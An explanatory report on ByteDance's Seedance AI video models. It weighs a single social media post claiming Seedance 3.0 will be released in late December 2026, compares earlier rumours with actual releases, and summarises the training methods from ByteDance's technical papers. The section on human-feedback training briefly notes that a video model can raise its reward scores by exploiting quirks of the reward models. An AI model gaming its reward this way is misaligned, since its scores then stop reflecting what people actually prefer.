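# ByteDance's Seedance 3.0 video model and its reported release in late December 2026

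## What was reported, and what Seedance is

Seedance is a family of AI models that generate short videos from written descriptions, pictures and other material. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, develops the models and sells access to them. On 1 December 2026, TechNode's brief news item *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to release the next version, Seedance 3.0, before the end of the month. The only source for the timing is a social media post on 30 November by Junie Lau, a filmmaker who works with AI, which TechNode learned of through Chinese coverage. ITBear's *Seedance 3.0新动态* (2026), part of that coverage, describes Lau as a young director and the first Chinese artist to work officially with Sora, OpenAI's rival video model. ByteDance has not confirmed the reported release or announced any capabilities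 for version 3.0.

### What goes in and what comes out

A video generation model is trained on a large collection of existing clips and then makes new ones on request. The user types a description, called a prompt, and gets back a video, which in newer models includes a soundtrack. Seedance 1.0, the first version, took 41.4 seconds to make five seconds of full-HD video on an Nvidia L20 chip, according to *Tech Report of Seedance 1.0 Is Now Publicly Available* (2025), the launch note from ByteDance Seed, the research group that builds the models.

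Version 2.0's clips are also short, at 4 to 15 seconds, and have a resolution of 480p or 720p (full HD is 1080p), according to ByteDance Seed's technical paper *Seedance 2.0* (2026). Users can choose among six frame shapes, from very wide to the upright format of a phone screen, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

A short clip can contain several shots, though. Even Seedance 1.0 could cut two or three times within ten seconds. In one demonstration prompt from its launch note, a detective enters a dim room, looks over the clues on a table and picks something up, and then the view changes to show him thinking. The model generates all of this in one run. Generating each shot separately would risk changing the detective's face or coat between shots.

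Software companies that build on Seedance send their requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. According to the documentation of Scenario, a company that resells access to many such models, a request to Seedance 1.0 pro needs only a prompt. The customer can also add a picture for the first frame, another for the last, a resolution, and a length in seconds, which defaults to five.

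ByteDance sorts what its models do into three tasks, according to what the user supplies.

In text-to-video, the written prompt is the model's only input. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) gives an example prompt for a close-up of hands scratching frosted glass, rubbing plush fabric and pinching bubble wrap, with matching sounds and no music. The model has to invent whatever the prompt leaves out, such as the surface under the objects. A user who has a definite picture in mind therefore needs to write a long prompt, and the one for a figure-skating scene in the same announcement is well over a hundred words.

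In image-to-video, a picture becomes the opening frame and the prompt mostly describes what happens next. ByteDance's example is a girl hanging up laundry. In the two-sentence prompt, she finishes with one piece of clothing, takes another from the bucket and shakes it hard. The prompt doesn't describe the girl or the place, because the picture shows both. The obvious household use would be to animate a family photograph, but ByteDance requires anyone who wants to use a real person's portrait as the subject to first pass an identity check or have legal authorisation.

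Reference-to-video is the newest of the tasks. The user supplies several files and explains in the prompt what each one is for. In ByteDance's example, a 15-second short film, the shooting script comes from one image, the character from a second, the setting from a third and the props from a fourth. The model does not have to reproduce any of these images exactly. For example, it can keep the character's looks from the second image but show the character in a new place and pose. References can also be video clips, from which the model might copy a camera movement, or sound recordings, from which it might copy a voice.

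The number of files a model accepts affects how much of a scene a user can specify with references. Version 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three sound clips, and version 2.5 accepts up to thirty, ten and ten. A concert scene in ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the announcement of version 2.5, uses eighteen images: one for the hall, one each for the singer, the pianist, the cello and the violin, and thirteen for the rest of the orchestra, the choir and the audience seating. Version 2.0 accepts only half that many images, so a user of the older model would have had to generate much of the cast without reference images.

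ByteDance also counts extension and editing as reference-to-video, since in both cases the user supplies an existing clip. Extension continues the clip. In one demonstration, a small boy runs through an underground train with a football, and the new 30 seconds have to keep the same boy, pursuer and visual style. Editing changes part of a clip and leaves the rest as it was. Another demonstration keeps everything in a breakfast scene, including the toast popping up, and changes only the camera's path.

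### Who does what inside ByteDance

Seedance reaches the public through so many ByteDance brands that a reader of the news could easily take one model for four or five.

ByteDance Seed is the research group that trains the models and writes the launch announcements and technical papers. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business, sells API access to other companies. Outside China, the same kind of service is called BytePlus.

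Ordinary users reach Seedance through ByteDance's apps. Jimeng, called Dreamina internationally, generates images and video. Doubao is a chatbot with a video function. CapCut, called Jianying in China, is a video editor that people were using long before it included a generator. It has by far the largest audience of the three, which The Batch put at 736 million people a month on mobile devices, second only to ChatGPT among consumer AI products. ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut in spring 2026 for paying users in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, Japan, the United States and parts of Europe.

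The names are confusing because each channel labels the model for its own customers. On Volcano Engine, the model IDs begin with the name of the chatbot, Doubao. *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first version's ID as "Doubao-Seedance-1.0-pro", and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) follows the same pattern. Version 2.0 is "doubao-seedance-2-0-260128", where the last six digits look like a date, 28 January 2026. On Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of two unnamed models, version 2.0 is listed as "dreamina-seedance-2.0-720p". Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, advises treating Seedance, Dreamina, Jimeng, Doubao and CapCut as one underlying model. That is a fair rule of thumb for video generation but a loose description of the products, since a chatbot and an editing program also do many other things.

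Seedance 2.0 may behave differently depending on where it is sold. CapCut blocks input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, but The Batch could not establish whether equivalent safeguards cover videos made through outside resellers. ByteDance also offers a faster variant, Seedance 2.0 Fast. A report that "Seedance" can or cannot do something may therefore apply only to a particular version or seller. Prices also vary by seller. In the spring, the reseller Higgsfield charged $0.30 per second of finished 720p video from the standard model, or $4.50 for a full 15-second clip, and $0.24 per second for the fast variant. Film-makers usually discard several attempts for each one they keep, and they pay for all of them.

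### Four versions in fourteen months

ByteDance released four numbered versions of Seedance between June 2025 and July 2026. Its announcements establish most of the basic facts about them, but a few remain unclear.

The maximum clip length of Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 pro is unclear. The launch note for 1.0 describes a 10-second video, while the reseller Scenario lets customers request 2 to 12 seconds. ByteDance Seed's announcement of 1.5 pro, *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025), gives no maximum, but the documentation of Imagine.art, another reseller, lists a limit of 12 seconds.

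The technology news site The Decoder reported that Seedance 1.0 did not generate sound, and ByteDance listed audio among its plans for future research.

The announcement of Seedance 2.0 is dated 12 February 2026 but describes the model as already launched. According to the technical paper, it was released in early February. Some coverage dates the release of version 2.5 to 30 July, but ByteDance's own announcement gives 31 July. Digital Applied had already listed version 2.5 as announced in a post of 23 June, more than five weeks before anyone could use it.

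| Version | Release | Longest single pass | Sound | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 June 2025 | 10 s in ByteDance Seed's launch note; 12 s at Scenario | No | Several shots within one clip; text-to-video and image-to-video in a single model |
| 1.5 pro | 16 December 2025 | 12 s at Imagine.art; no figure in ByteDance's launch announcement | Yes | Sound and picture generated together, with lip movements that follow the speech |
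| 2.0 | Early February 2026 | 15 s | Yes, in stereo | Reference-to-video from images, clips and sounds; editing and extension |
| 2.5 | 31 July 2026 | 30 s | Yes | Double the length; about three times as many reference files; editing by timestamp |

"Single pass" in the table means one run of the model, without extension or joining. ByteDance says version 2.5 can produce a video several minutes long through repeated extension, but each extension is a new run, so a face or a room may change.

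The step from 1.0 to 1.5 pro probably mattered most to people who wanted to tell stories. With a silent model, a user who needs dialogue has to record or synthesise the voices separately, then match the lip movements to them. Version 1.5 pro generates speech and lip movements together. It handles Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Indonesian, as well as regional speech such as Cantonese and Sichuanese. ByteDance demonstrated this with a panda that complains in Sichuanese about tough bamboo.

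Version 2.5 added timestamps, which let the user specify a span of seconds in a clip and describe what to change there. The rest of the clip is meant to stay the same. If a 30-second clip is right except for a gesture between the fourth and seventh seconds, the user can request a change to that gesture instead of running the whole clip again, which may lose the parts that worked. Timestamps can also be used in the initial prompt, to assign one action or camera movement to the first four seconds and another to the next three.

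ByteDance also admits to faults in its announcements, and for all three releases from 1.5 pro onwards these have included problems with scenes of several characters. In December 2025 the company said it wanted to improve dialogue among several characters. In February 2026 it listed the consistency of multiple subjects, and in July the stability of scenes in which several subjects interact. The later models may well fail less often in such scenes.

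In October, ByteDance raised Seedance 2.5's maximum resolution from 1080p to 4K and gave 20 studios and directors around the world access to the 4K version, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

On 2 December, two days after Lau's post, ByteDance launched Seedance Space, a different model from the one Lau had written about. It makes 180-degree video for a virtual-reality headset, with a separate image for each eye so that the viewer sees depth. The headset comes from ByteDance's PICO unit and starts at ¥13,499 (about $2,000) in China. *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* (Lignel, 2026) reports that the Seed group built the model on top of version 2.5, and that ByteDance has published no maximum clip length and no plans for an API. Because Seedance Space is a specialised version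 of the current generation, its launch is not evidence for or against the story about 3.0.

A new general-purpose version would matter first to people who use these tools to make films, advertisements and short dramas. Length, reference files and editing determine how much of a scene they can generate in one run and how much they must patch together or pay to generate again. Rival developers also have reason to watch. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, and by September, according to the TMTPost (钛媒体) article *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, Seedance had topped the video rankings for half a year while the industry looked for a cheaper substitute. Regulators would face a familiar problem, since the release of version 2.0 in China soon led to a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, and to demands from six Hollywood studios that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted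 work.

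## How strong the evidence for a December release is

The only evidence that ByteDance will release Seedance 3.0 in late December is a post on X by Junie Lau. Four outlets reported it within little more than a day, which makes the story look better supported than it is. Lau may still be right. Late December would come about five months after version 2.5, and ByteDance launched version 1.5 pro in mid-December last year. But a mid-January release would fit the company's habits just as well.

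### One post, four articles

ITBear published its article at 12:32 on 30 November, the day of the post, and named only "the internet" as its source. The consumer technology site CNMO covered the post the same day. The financial news site 金融界 (JRJ) followed at 15:48 with *博主透露字节Seedance 3.0预计2026年12月底推出* (2026), which credited CNMO. According to a notice under the item, AI generated the text from third-party data, so it seems unlikely that anyone at JRJ contacted Lau or ByteDance. TechNode published its English version on the afternoon of 1 December, Beijing time, and linked to CNMO as its only source.

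Four outlets have reported the release date, in two languages, but all their articles trace back to Lau, so an error by Lau would appear in all of them. Confirmation would have to come from someone who learned the date independently, such as a person at a studio testing the model or a customer whom Volcano Engine has told when to expect it.

The wording also became firmer from one report to the next. ITBear put "perhaps" (或) in its headline. 金融界 wrote that Lau had "revealed" (透露) an expected date. TechNode wrote that Lau "disclosed the timetable" and that ByteDance "is reportedly preparing" the release. "Disclosed" implies knowledge, so a TechNode reader would naturally assume that Lau had seen an internal schedule. None of the three articles explains how Lau got the date or describes any preparations at ByteDance.

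All three paraphrase the post and give only the model's name and a release in late December. They don't specify the day, the model's capabilities, its price, or the countries or apps where it would be available. Someone could have guessed the name without inside knowledge, since 3.0 is the obvious next number, so the date is the only real information in the story.

### Who Junie Lau is

Lau is a director and production designer who lives in London and Shanghai and makes fashion films, music videos and advertisements, according to *Junie Lau*, a biography by the production company The Sweetshop. She has worked with AI since February 2022, which is early for a film-maker. Her music video "The Court" won an AI short film contest held by Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Another of her short films won silver at the AI film festival run by Runway, which develops video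 models. She worked with 50 other film-makers on "Our T2 Remake", a 90-minute AI feature that premiered in Hollywood in March 2024.

So Lau is a known figure with a reputation to lose, and AI companies do talk to her. The Sweetshop mentions close connections with two more, Luma AI and Pika, but doesn't mention ByteDance. Lau has no other known tie to the company.

That absence is limited evidence because the biography may be old. Its latest date is March 2024, and it also doesn't mention the work with Sora that ITBear reports. In The Sweetshop's September 2024 interview, *Meet Junie Lau*, Lau named eleven AI tools that she had used on two films. None was ByteDance's, but ByteDance didn't release the first Seedance until nine months later.

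Someone like Lau could learn a release date through early access, which developers of video models give film-makers partly to find faults and partly to have good clips ready for the launch. ByteDance did this with the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 in October. Lau may have had early access or know someone who did, but she may also have repeated something she heard third-hand or made an informed guess. Her standing with other AI companies makes her post more credible than one from an anonymous account, but it doesn't show how she arrived at the date.

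### How the advance reports about version 2.5 held up

Before the last release there were several weeks of announcements and rumours, and these can now be compared with what ByteDance delivered.

ByteDance presented Seedance 2.5 on 23 June 2026 at FORCE, Volcano Engine's conference, which ITBear's *火山引擎FORCE大会* (2026) covered. According to Digital Applied, the company showed 2.5 as a beta and did not release it that day. ITBear's *火山引擎新动态* (2026) also treated the launch as still to come. According to another ITBear headline from those days, internal testing was nearly over and the launch would come in July. Some reports gave early July, and one rumour gave 9 July.

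| | Announced or rumoured in June and July | What ByteDance delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July; "early July"; 9 July | 31 July |
| Length | Three minutes (rumour) | 30 seconds in a single pass, several minutes through repeated extension |
| Reference files | Up to 50 | 50: 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound clips |
| Editing | Changing one element while the rest of the clip stays the same | Editing by timestamp, with green-screen, camera and reference-based editing |
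| Resolution | 4K | At most 720p or 1080p at launch; 4K from October |

The release came on 31 July, which fit the looser forecast of "July" but was 22 days later than the forecast of 9 July. "Late December" is a narrower window than "July", covering only about ten days. If 3.0 slipped by the same 22 days, it would arrive between 12 and 22 January.

The three-minute rumour was probably a distorted account of what version 2.5 can do. Version 2.5 can extend a video to three minutes, but that takes six runs of the model. A model that generated three minutes in a single run would be a different and much more impressive product.

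At the June conference, ByteDance announced 4K output for Seedance 2.0, but some outlets mistakenly attributed the upgrade to 2.5, according to *Seedance 2.5*, an explainer by the software vendor Miracamp. Miracamp says 2.5 was limited to 720p at its public release, with 1080p following on some platforms. EconoTimes gives 1080p as the limit before October. For a time, then, customers who needed 4K were better off with the older model.

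The details ByteDance presented on stage were largely accurate. Digital Applied's summary of the presentation, published five weeks before the launch, gave the right number of reference files and described the editing fairly. The errors were in rumours about dates and length, and in coverage that mixed up two models.

This comparison gives Lau's report little support. By the time people were predicting specific days in July 2026, ByteDance had shown the model in public and testers were using it. Only the test's end date was unknown. For version 3.0, nobody outside the company has described a test or shown a clip that ByteDance confirms. Lau's date therefore has less evidence behind it than the rumour of 9 July, which was wrong by three weeks.

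### What would count as a release

Whether Lau turns out to be right could also depend on what counts as a release. ITBear's short article uses two verbs for what is supposed to happen in December. 发布 can mean either unveiling or releasing a product, while 推出 is closer to bringing it out. For Seedance 2.5, the unveiling and the release were separate events, and several others followed.

| Step for version 2.5 | Date in 2026 | Days after the stage announcement |
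|---|---|---|
| ByteDance presents the model at FORCE, as a beta | 23 June | 0 |
| Launch in ByteDance's own apps | 31 July | 38 |
| Reseller Higgsfield still advertises it as coming | 10 August | 48 |
| 4K version for 20 studios and directors | 22 October | 121 |
| 4K version through the API | 16 November | 146 |

A stage announcement doesn't give the public access to a model, but it helps customers plan and may persuade some to wait rather than sign up with a rival. During a closed test, a few chosen businesses or artists use the model, often before it is finished. Their clips can spread widely online and make it look as if the model has been released.

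The 31 July launch of Seedance 2.5 was in ByteDance's own apps. 第一财经's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026), a brief report in the Chinese business daily Yicai, describes a gradual rollout in Jimeng and the professional version of Doubao, with the API to follow "soon" on Volcano Engine's model platform. Outside China, Dreamina (2026) announced 2.5 on the same day, together with an image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro.

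The API matters more than the apps to companies that sell Seedance inside their own products. Higgsfield, an American start-up of about 150 people, develops no video models of its own and passes its customers' requests to Seedance, Google's Veo, Kling and others. On 10 August, 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* quoted a recent Higgsfield advertisement that promised new subscribers seven days of unlimited use once Seedance 2.5 arrived on the platform. Higgsfield customers were still waiting for a model that Jimeng users had begun to receive ten days earlier. TikTok has also added 2.5 to Symphony, its tool for advertisers, with its own labels and moderation filters. Someone could date the model's release from its arrival on any of these channels.

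The 4K version took the longest to release. EconoTimes reported that 20 studios and directors received it on 22 October, when about 20 works were in trials and one was due on satellite television as early as November. Other companies could not order 4K through the API until 16 November, so that work may have aired before most of ByteDance's customers could buy the tool.

Version 2.0 had no single release date either. Clips were circulating on X on 8 February, and PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) reported on 9 February that ByteDance had released the model "this weekend". The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* reported that only a limited group of users had access. ByteDance officially announced the model on 12 February, and CapCut users abroad got it later.

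A presentation of 3.0 on 28 December, a test with invited directors or a launch in Jimeng could each count as the release that Lau predicted. Only the Jimeng launch would give ordinary users access, mostly in China. A company that needs 3.0 through the API, or through a reseller such as Higgsfield, might not get it in December even if Lau is right, since 2.5 reached those customers later than it reached app users.

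### Counting the days between versions

Seedance 2.5 came out 169 days after 2.0, counting from 12 February to 31 July. If version 3.0 came out between 21 and 31 December, the gap would be 143 to 153 days. A gap two to four weeks shorter than the last one is entirely possible.

There are only two earlier gaps to compare it with. ByteDance took 188 days to get from 1.0 to 1.5 pro, but only 58 to get from 1.5 pro to 2.0. The average of all three gaps is 138 days, which would put version 3.0 on 16 December. That date gives Lau little support, because none of the three gaps is within a month of the average.

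The shortest past gap between Seedance releases would have put 3.0 on 27 September 2026, and the longest would put it on 4 February 2027. A late December release fits that range, but so would one in October, November or January. The gaps therefore give no reason to favour late December over the weeks on either side of it.

Measuring the gaps between versions differently changes the expected date. The step from 1.0 to 2.0, the only previous one between whole-number versions, took 246 days. Late December would be 312 to 322 days after 2.0, so by this count 3.0 is already overdue. If 2.5 is dated from its presentation in June instead of its launch, it came only 131 days after 2.0, and late December would be 181 to 191 days after that presentation. With so few versions, choosing a different starting point can produce a pattern that fits almost any date.

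The gaps between earlier releases also reflect different kinds of work. Sound and reference-to-video were new abilities, while 2.5 mostly extended what 2.0 could already do. How long 3.0 takes will depend on how much ByteDance changes, and the company has not said what it is changing.

### Signs from ByteDance

A company that is about to launch a large model usually leaves some traces beforehand. For Seedance 3.0 there are few, if any.

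ByteDance presented Seedance 2.5 at the FORCE conference, but the 2026 conference took place in June, and there is no sign so far of another in December. ByteDance doesn't need a conference to release 3.0, though, since it launched 2.5 with an online announcement.

The lack of any official word counts somewhat against a late December release. ByteDance presented 2.5 publicly 38 days before launching it. The same notice for 3.0 would have meant a presentation between 13 and 23 November, and none took place. But a sudden launch would have a precedent, because a limited group of users had 2.0 before ByteDance officially announced it.

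ByteDance has not denied the report either, but it would probably stay silent whether or not the date is right. Only five days have passed since Lau's post, and a company has little reason to comment on every date that appears on X. ByteDance executives do sometimes respond to rumours. In June, according to an ITBear headline, Volcano Engine's president Tan Dai rejected a rumour about Seedance's revenue and said the real figure was lower, but he was at a conference with many journalists present.

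The recent 4K release is weak evidence against Lau, because ByteDance is apparently willing to upgrade a model shortly before replacing it. In June, it announced 4K for version 2.0 at the same conference where it presented 2.5, which launched about five weeks later. ByteDance began selling 4K output from 2.5 through the API only on 16 November, so a late December release of 3.0 would leave a similar gap of five or six weeks. Upgrading a model so late may still make sense, perhaps because professional customers keep using a version they know.

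### Three launches in two days

ByteDance launched three other models in early December. TechNode's headlines for 1 December include the launch of Seed Audio 1.5, a sound model that accepts video as a reference and produces separate audio tracks. The next day, ByteDance launched Seed TTS 3.0, a text-to-speech model with more than 1,000 voices, over 100 languages and 17 Chinese dialects, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026). It also launched Seedance Space, an immersive video model, that day.

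These launches could be the start of a series that ends with Seedance 3.0, and they at least show that ByteDance isn't saving all its releases for the new year. The company tends to release models together, as it did with Doubao 2.1 Pro and Seedance 2.5 in June and with Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro in July.

The same facts could also mean that Seedance 3.0 is not close to release. If it were, early December would have been a good time to announce it, alongside two sound models that film-makers could use with it, but ByteDance did not. Neither reading deserves much weight. Both rest on guesses about how ByteDance plans its releases, and the company releases models so often that it will have launched something shortly before almost any date.

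Seedance 3.0 doesn't seem to need the separate sound models either, because Seedance already generates its own sound. The "3.0" in Seed TTS 3.0 isn't evidence about Seedance, since ByteDance numbers each model family separately. Seed Audio, for example, reached only version 1.5 in the same week.

Seedance Space is the closest to Seedance 3.0 in name, but ByteDance probably timed its launch to suit a new headset. It launched the model at the presentation of the PICO Space Pro, as 东方财富网's *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* (2026) reports, and the headset needed content. The company planned to have more than 3,000 minutes of AI-generated immersive video available on the first day. It also said that a 20-minute film made with Space would cost a fifteenth as much as one made with conventional filming and computer graphics, and take a fifth of the time. Preparation with a model based on version 2.5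 must have begun well before Lau's post, so whether 3.0 arrives in three weeks or three months would have made little difference to the launch.

The launches may matter more as a source of mistaken claims about Seedance 3.0. In June, people attributed a 4K feature of Seedance 2.0 to Seedance 2.5. This month, someone could just as easily attribute to Seedance 3.0 the thousand voices of Seed TTS, the separate audio tracks of Seed Audio or the 180-degree picture of Seedance Space.

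### "Seedance 3.0" before November

The name "Seedance 3.0" was in use long before Lau's post, mostly in advertising. In April, LlamaGen, an AI image and video company, already had a page titled *Seedance 3.0 AI Video Generator*, with a logo for the model and a prompt box. A hurried visitor could easily have mistaken the page for the product, but its text calls it a preview and lists upgrades that LlamaGen expected, such as longer continuous scenes and better control through reference files.

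An unofficial website about the model, *Seedance 3* (2026), was also online by 14 May. It described Seedance 3 as one of the most searched new topics in AI video and attributed the interest to the release of version 2.0. It acknowledged that ByteDance Seed's public catalogue had no product page or release date for the model.

The boldest example is 新浪网's *Seedance 3.0 AI 视频生成器* (2026), a promotional article that appeared on the Chinese portal Sina on 24 June, the day after ByteDance presented version 2.5 and before ordinary users could get it. The article advertised a "Seedance 3.0" that could make 4K video with several shots, and quoted a supposed customer who said it had completely changed their way of working.

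None of these pages supports Lau's date. They show that sellers were using the name to attract customers at least seven months before anyone reported a release, and Lau's post gives them a reason to do it again. A website that offers "Seedance 3.0" in the last week of December may well be running an older model under the new name.

A model ID for version 3.0 in Volcano Engine's documentation would be far stronger evidence than a post on X, because it would come from ByteDance itself. If the last digits of version 2.0's model ID are a date, ByteDance had finalized that version 15 days before the official announcement.

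## How Seedance works, from ByteDance's technical papers

ByteDance has published less about how Seedance works with each new version. *Seedance 1.0* describes almost the whole process, from choosing training clips to speeding up the finished model. *Seedance 1.5 pro* outlines how the model makes sound in its opening pages, and the rest is test results. *Seedance 2.0* is mostly test results from the start, and version 2.5 has a launch announcement but no known technical paper. Any account of how Seedance works is therefore mainly about version 1.0, from June 2025, and ByteDance may have replaced any part of it since.

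### Compressing the video

A 15-second clip at 720p and 24 frames a second has 360 frames of 1280 × 720 pixels. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the clip comes to almost a billion numbers. Generating all of them directly would be far too slow. Seedance 1.0 instead generates a compressed version of the clip, which a separate network turns into pixels.

ByteDance trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder shrinks a video and the decoder rebuilds it. In Seedance 1.0, the encoder shrinks video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width. It replaces each block of four frames by 16 × 16 pixels, which holds 3,072 numbers, with a single position that holds 48, so the compressed clip is 64 times smaller than the original.

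The finished video can't look better than the decoder's best reconstruction. Training the two networks only to match pixels tends to give blurry results, so ByteDance also scored the rebuilt videos on how similar they would look to the originals to a person. It trained another network to distinguish rebuilt video from real video, and used it to push the decoder towards sharper textures.

The encoder produces each compressed frame using only current and earlier frames. It compresses the first frame on its own, so it can treat a photograph as a one-frame video. This allowed ByteDance to train on pictures and videos together.

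### From noise to a clip

The network that generates the video is a diffusion transformer. In training, it receives a compressed clip mixed with random noise and learns to predict how to remove the noise. Once it does this well, it can start from pure noise and produce a new clip.

ByteDance used a version of this called flow matching with velocity prediction. The paper names the method without printing a formula, but the usual form is short. The noisy clip is

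xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

where x₀ is the clean compressed clip, ε is random noise of the same size, and t is the noise level, from 0 (only video) to 1 (only noise). As t rises, every number in the clip moves in a straight line from its clean value to its noise value. The velocity of that movement is ε − x₀, and the network learns to predict it. Training makes the following error as small as possible, averaged over many clips, noise samples and noise levels:

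‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

Here v is the network's prediction, c is the condition (the prompt and any picture with it), and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose one number in the clip has the clean value 0.8 and the noise value −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. A network that predicts −1.2 can recover the clean value, because 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

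The model turns noise into a clip in small steps, making a new prediction from the slightly cleaner result each time. A step of size Δ changes xₜ into xₜ − Δ · v(xₜ, t, c). A single step from pure noise would produce a blur, because the same noise is compatible with countless clips and the prediction with the smallest error is roughly their average. Each step runs the whole network over the whole clip, which takes most of the computing time.

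ByteDance adds more noise to long or high-resolution clips during training. Neighbouring pixels in a large picture are nearly the same, so a network can average over them and recover the image despite noise that would completely hide a small picture. Without the extra noise, the model would get little training in generating the overall layout of a large scene.

#### How the parts of a clip affect one another

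In a video, a dancer's foot has to match both the floor beneath it and the same foot a moment earlier. Transformers handle such relations through attention. The network treats the clip as a long list of tokens, and for each token it calculates how relevant other tokens are and mixes in information from them. In Seedance 1.0, every compressed position is one token. Many similar models combine neighbouring positions into larger tokens, but ByteDance dropped that step because its encoder already compresses the video heavily.

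Comparing every token with every other token would take a lot of computation, so ByteDance used two kinds of layer. Spatial layers compare tokens within a single frame, while temporal layers compare tokens across all the frames, but only within the same small window of the picture. The model needs both kinds to track a ball rolling from the left edge to the right, because the ball passes through many windows.

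A language model turns the prompt into text tokens, which the spatial layers compare with the visual tokens. Each token also carries a code for its position. ByteDance extended these codes so that a training clip could contain several shots in order, each with its own caption. This allows version 1.0 to cut between shots within one run.

The same network handles text-to-video and image-to-video. Along with the noisy clip, it receives a second set of frames, which is blank except where the user has supplied a picture, and a mask that marks which of those frames to follow. For text-to-video, the whole second set is blank.

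Seedance 1.0 generates video in two stages. The base model makes a 480p video, and a second diffusion model, the refiner, uses it as a guide to produce a 720p or 1080p version. ByteDance started the refiner from a copy of the base model and then trained it on enlarged low-resolution videos. Using two stages saves a lot of computing, but the 480p video already determines the composition and movement. The refiner therefore probably can't do much about a hand that is in the wrong place, although it can sharpen it.

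### Clips, captions and rewritten prompts

*Seedance 1.0* says that ByteDance took its training videos from public and licensed repositories, which it does not name. Software detected shot changes and split the videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, keeping some neighbouring shots together. The reseller Scenario also limits the clips its customers can request from version 1.0 to 12 seconds, and this limit may come partly from the training material.

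Software then cleaned the clips. It cropped frames to remove logos, watermarks and subtitles, which would otherwise appear in generated videos. It discarded clips that were blurred, shaky, nearly motionless, violent or pornographic, and kept only the best of any group of nearly identical clips. Next, ByteDance removed some clips of the most common kinds and looked for more of the rare kinds, because a model trained on few examples of a certain camera movement, for instance, will reproduce it badly.

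Each clip needed a caption, and the captions largely determine how well a model follows instructions. If captions never mention the camera, for instance, the model cannot learn what a request for a slow pan means. ByteDance had people write detailed captions for a varied set of clips, then trained a captioning model on them to describe the rest in Chinese and English. The captions cover things that change, such as actions and camera movements, and things that stay the same, such as clothing and visual style.

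Few users write prompts in that form, so Seedance 1.0 uses a language model, which ByteDance built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, to expand each prompt into a detailed caption. Early versions of this rewriter sometimes changed what the user had asked for. ByteDance then collected pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites and trained the rewriter to prefer the correct ones. When a video leaves out something from the prompt, the cause could be either the rewriter or the video model.

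Training moved from easy material to hard. The model started with 256-pixel images, then trained on a mix of images and 3- to 12-second clips at 12 frames per second. The resolution then increased to 640 pixels, and finally the frame rate increased to 24 frames per second. Image-to-video made up one in five training tasks.

ByteDance then raised that share to 40%, using clips that scored well for beauty and movement. Some captions in this phase described only the motion and left out what the first frame already showed. A short prompt like the one for the girl hanging up laundry has the same form.

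### Fine-tuning and human ratings

A model at this stage imitates its training material, including the mediocre part. ByteDance next trained it on a much smaller set of excellent clips with captions that people had checked. The team defined several hundred categories of style and movement and collected clips for each. It trained separate models on different parts of this collection, then merged them into one to combine their strengths. It also stopped training early, because a model trained too long on a small set begins to repeat it and follows prompts less well.

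ByteDance then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared several videos for the same prompt and picked the best and worst on one quality at a time. The best video also had to be no worse than the worst one on the remaining qualities, so that a beautiful video with broken movement wouldn't count as a good example. ByteDance used these choices to train reward models, networks that predict how a person would judge a video.

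ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 with three reward models. The foundational reward model scores whether the video fits the prompt and whether bodies and objects keep their shape. The motion reward model scores visual faults and how lively the movement is. The aesthetic reward model scores only selected frames, on the grounds that a video's beauty depends mostly on its key frames. A model trained on a single overall score might learn to make attractive videos with very little movement.

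ByteDance then trained the video model to raise the combined score. The flow-matching formula helps here because the model can estimate the clean clip directly at any noise level, as in the example with 0.8. The reward models score that estimate, and training adjusts the video model's weights to raise the score. ByteDance reports that this worked better than three common alternatives (DPO, PPO and GRPO), but gives no figures for the comparison. Its published curves show all the reward scores rising steadily during training, so the optimisation worked. People may still not have liked the videos better, because a model can also raise its scores by exploiting quirks of the reward models. ByteDance tried to limit this by training in several rounds and updating the reward models in between.

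### The tenfold speed-up

Generating a clip in many steps is expensive, so ByteDance reduced the number of steps through distillation. This trains a "student" model to match the results of a many-step "teacher" model in a few steps.

The first technique divides the path from noise to video into segments. Within each segment, the student learns to jump from any point to the same end point. This alone made the transformer four times as fast, so a model that took 40 steps, for example, would take 10. The second technique aligns the student's noise predictions with the teacher's. The third trains the student against a network that has learned which outputs people prefer, to remove the faults that such large steps tend to cause.

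The rest of the gain came from engineering. ByteDance timed the decoder's stages and found that those closest to the final pixels were the slowest. A slimmer decoder ran twice as fast. The team also stored some numbers with less precision, skipped parts of the attention calculation that contributed little, and split long clips across several chips.

*Seedance 1.0* reports that these changes together made generation more than ten times as fast. A five-second clip in full HD took 41 seconds, instead of the seven minutes or more it would have taken without them. ByteDance says quality did not suffer, based on its own experts' ratings of four aspects of the videos. *Seedance 1.5 pro* also reports a speed-up of more than ten times. Each figure presumably compares a version with its own unaccelerated form, so the two can't be multiplied together.

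### Picture and sound together

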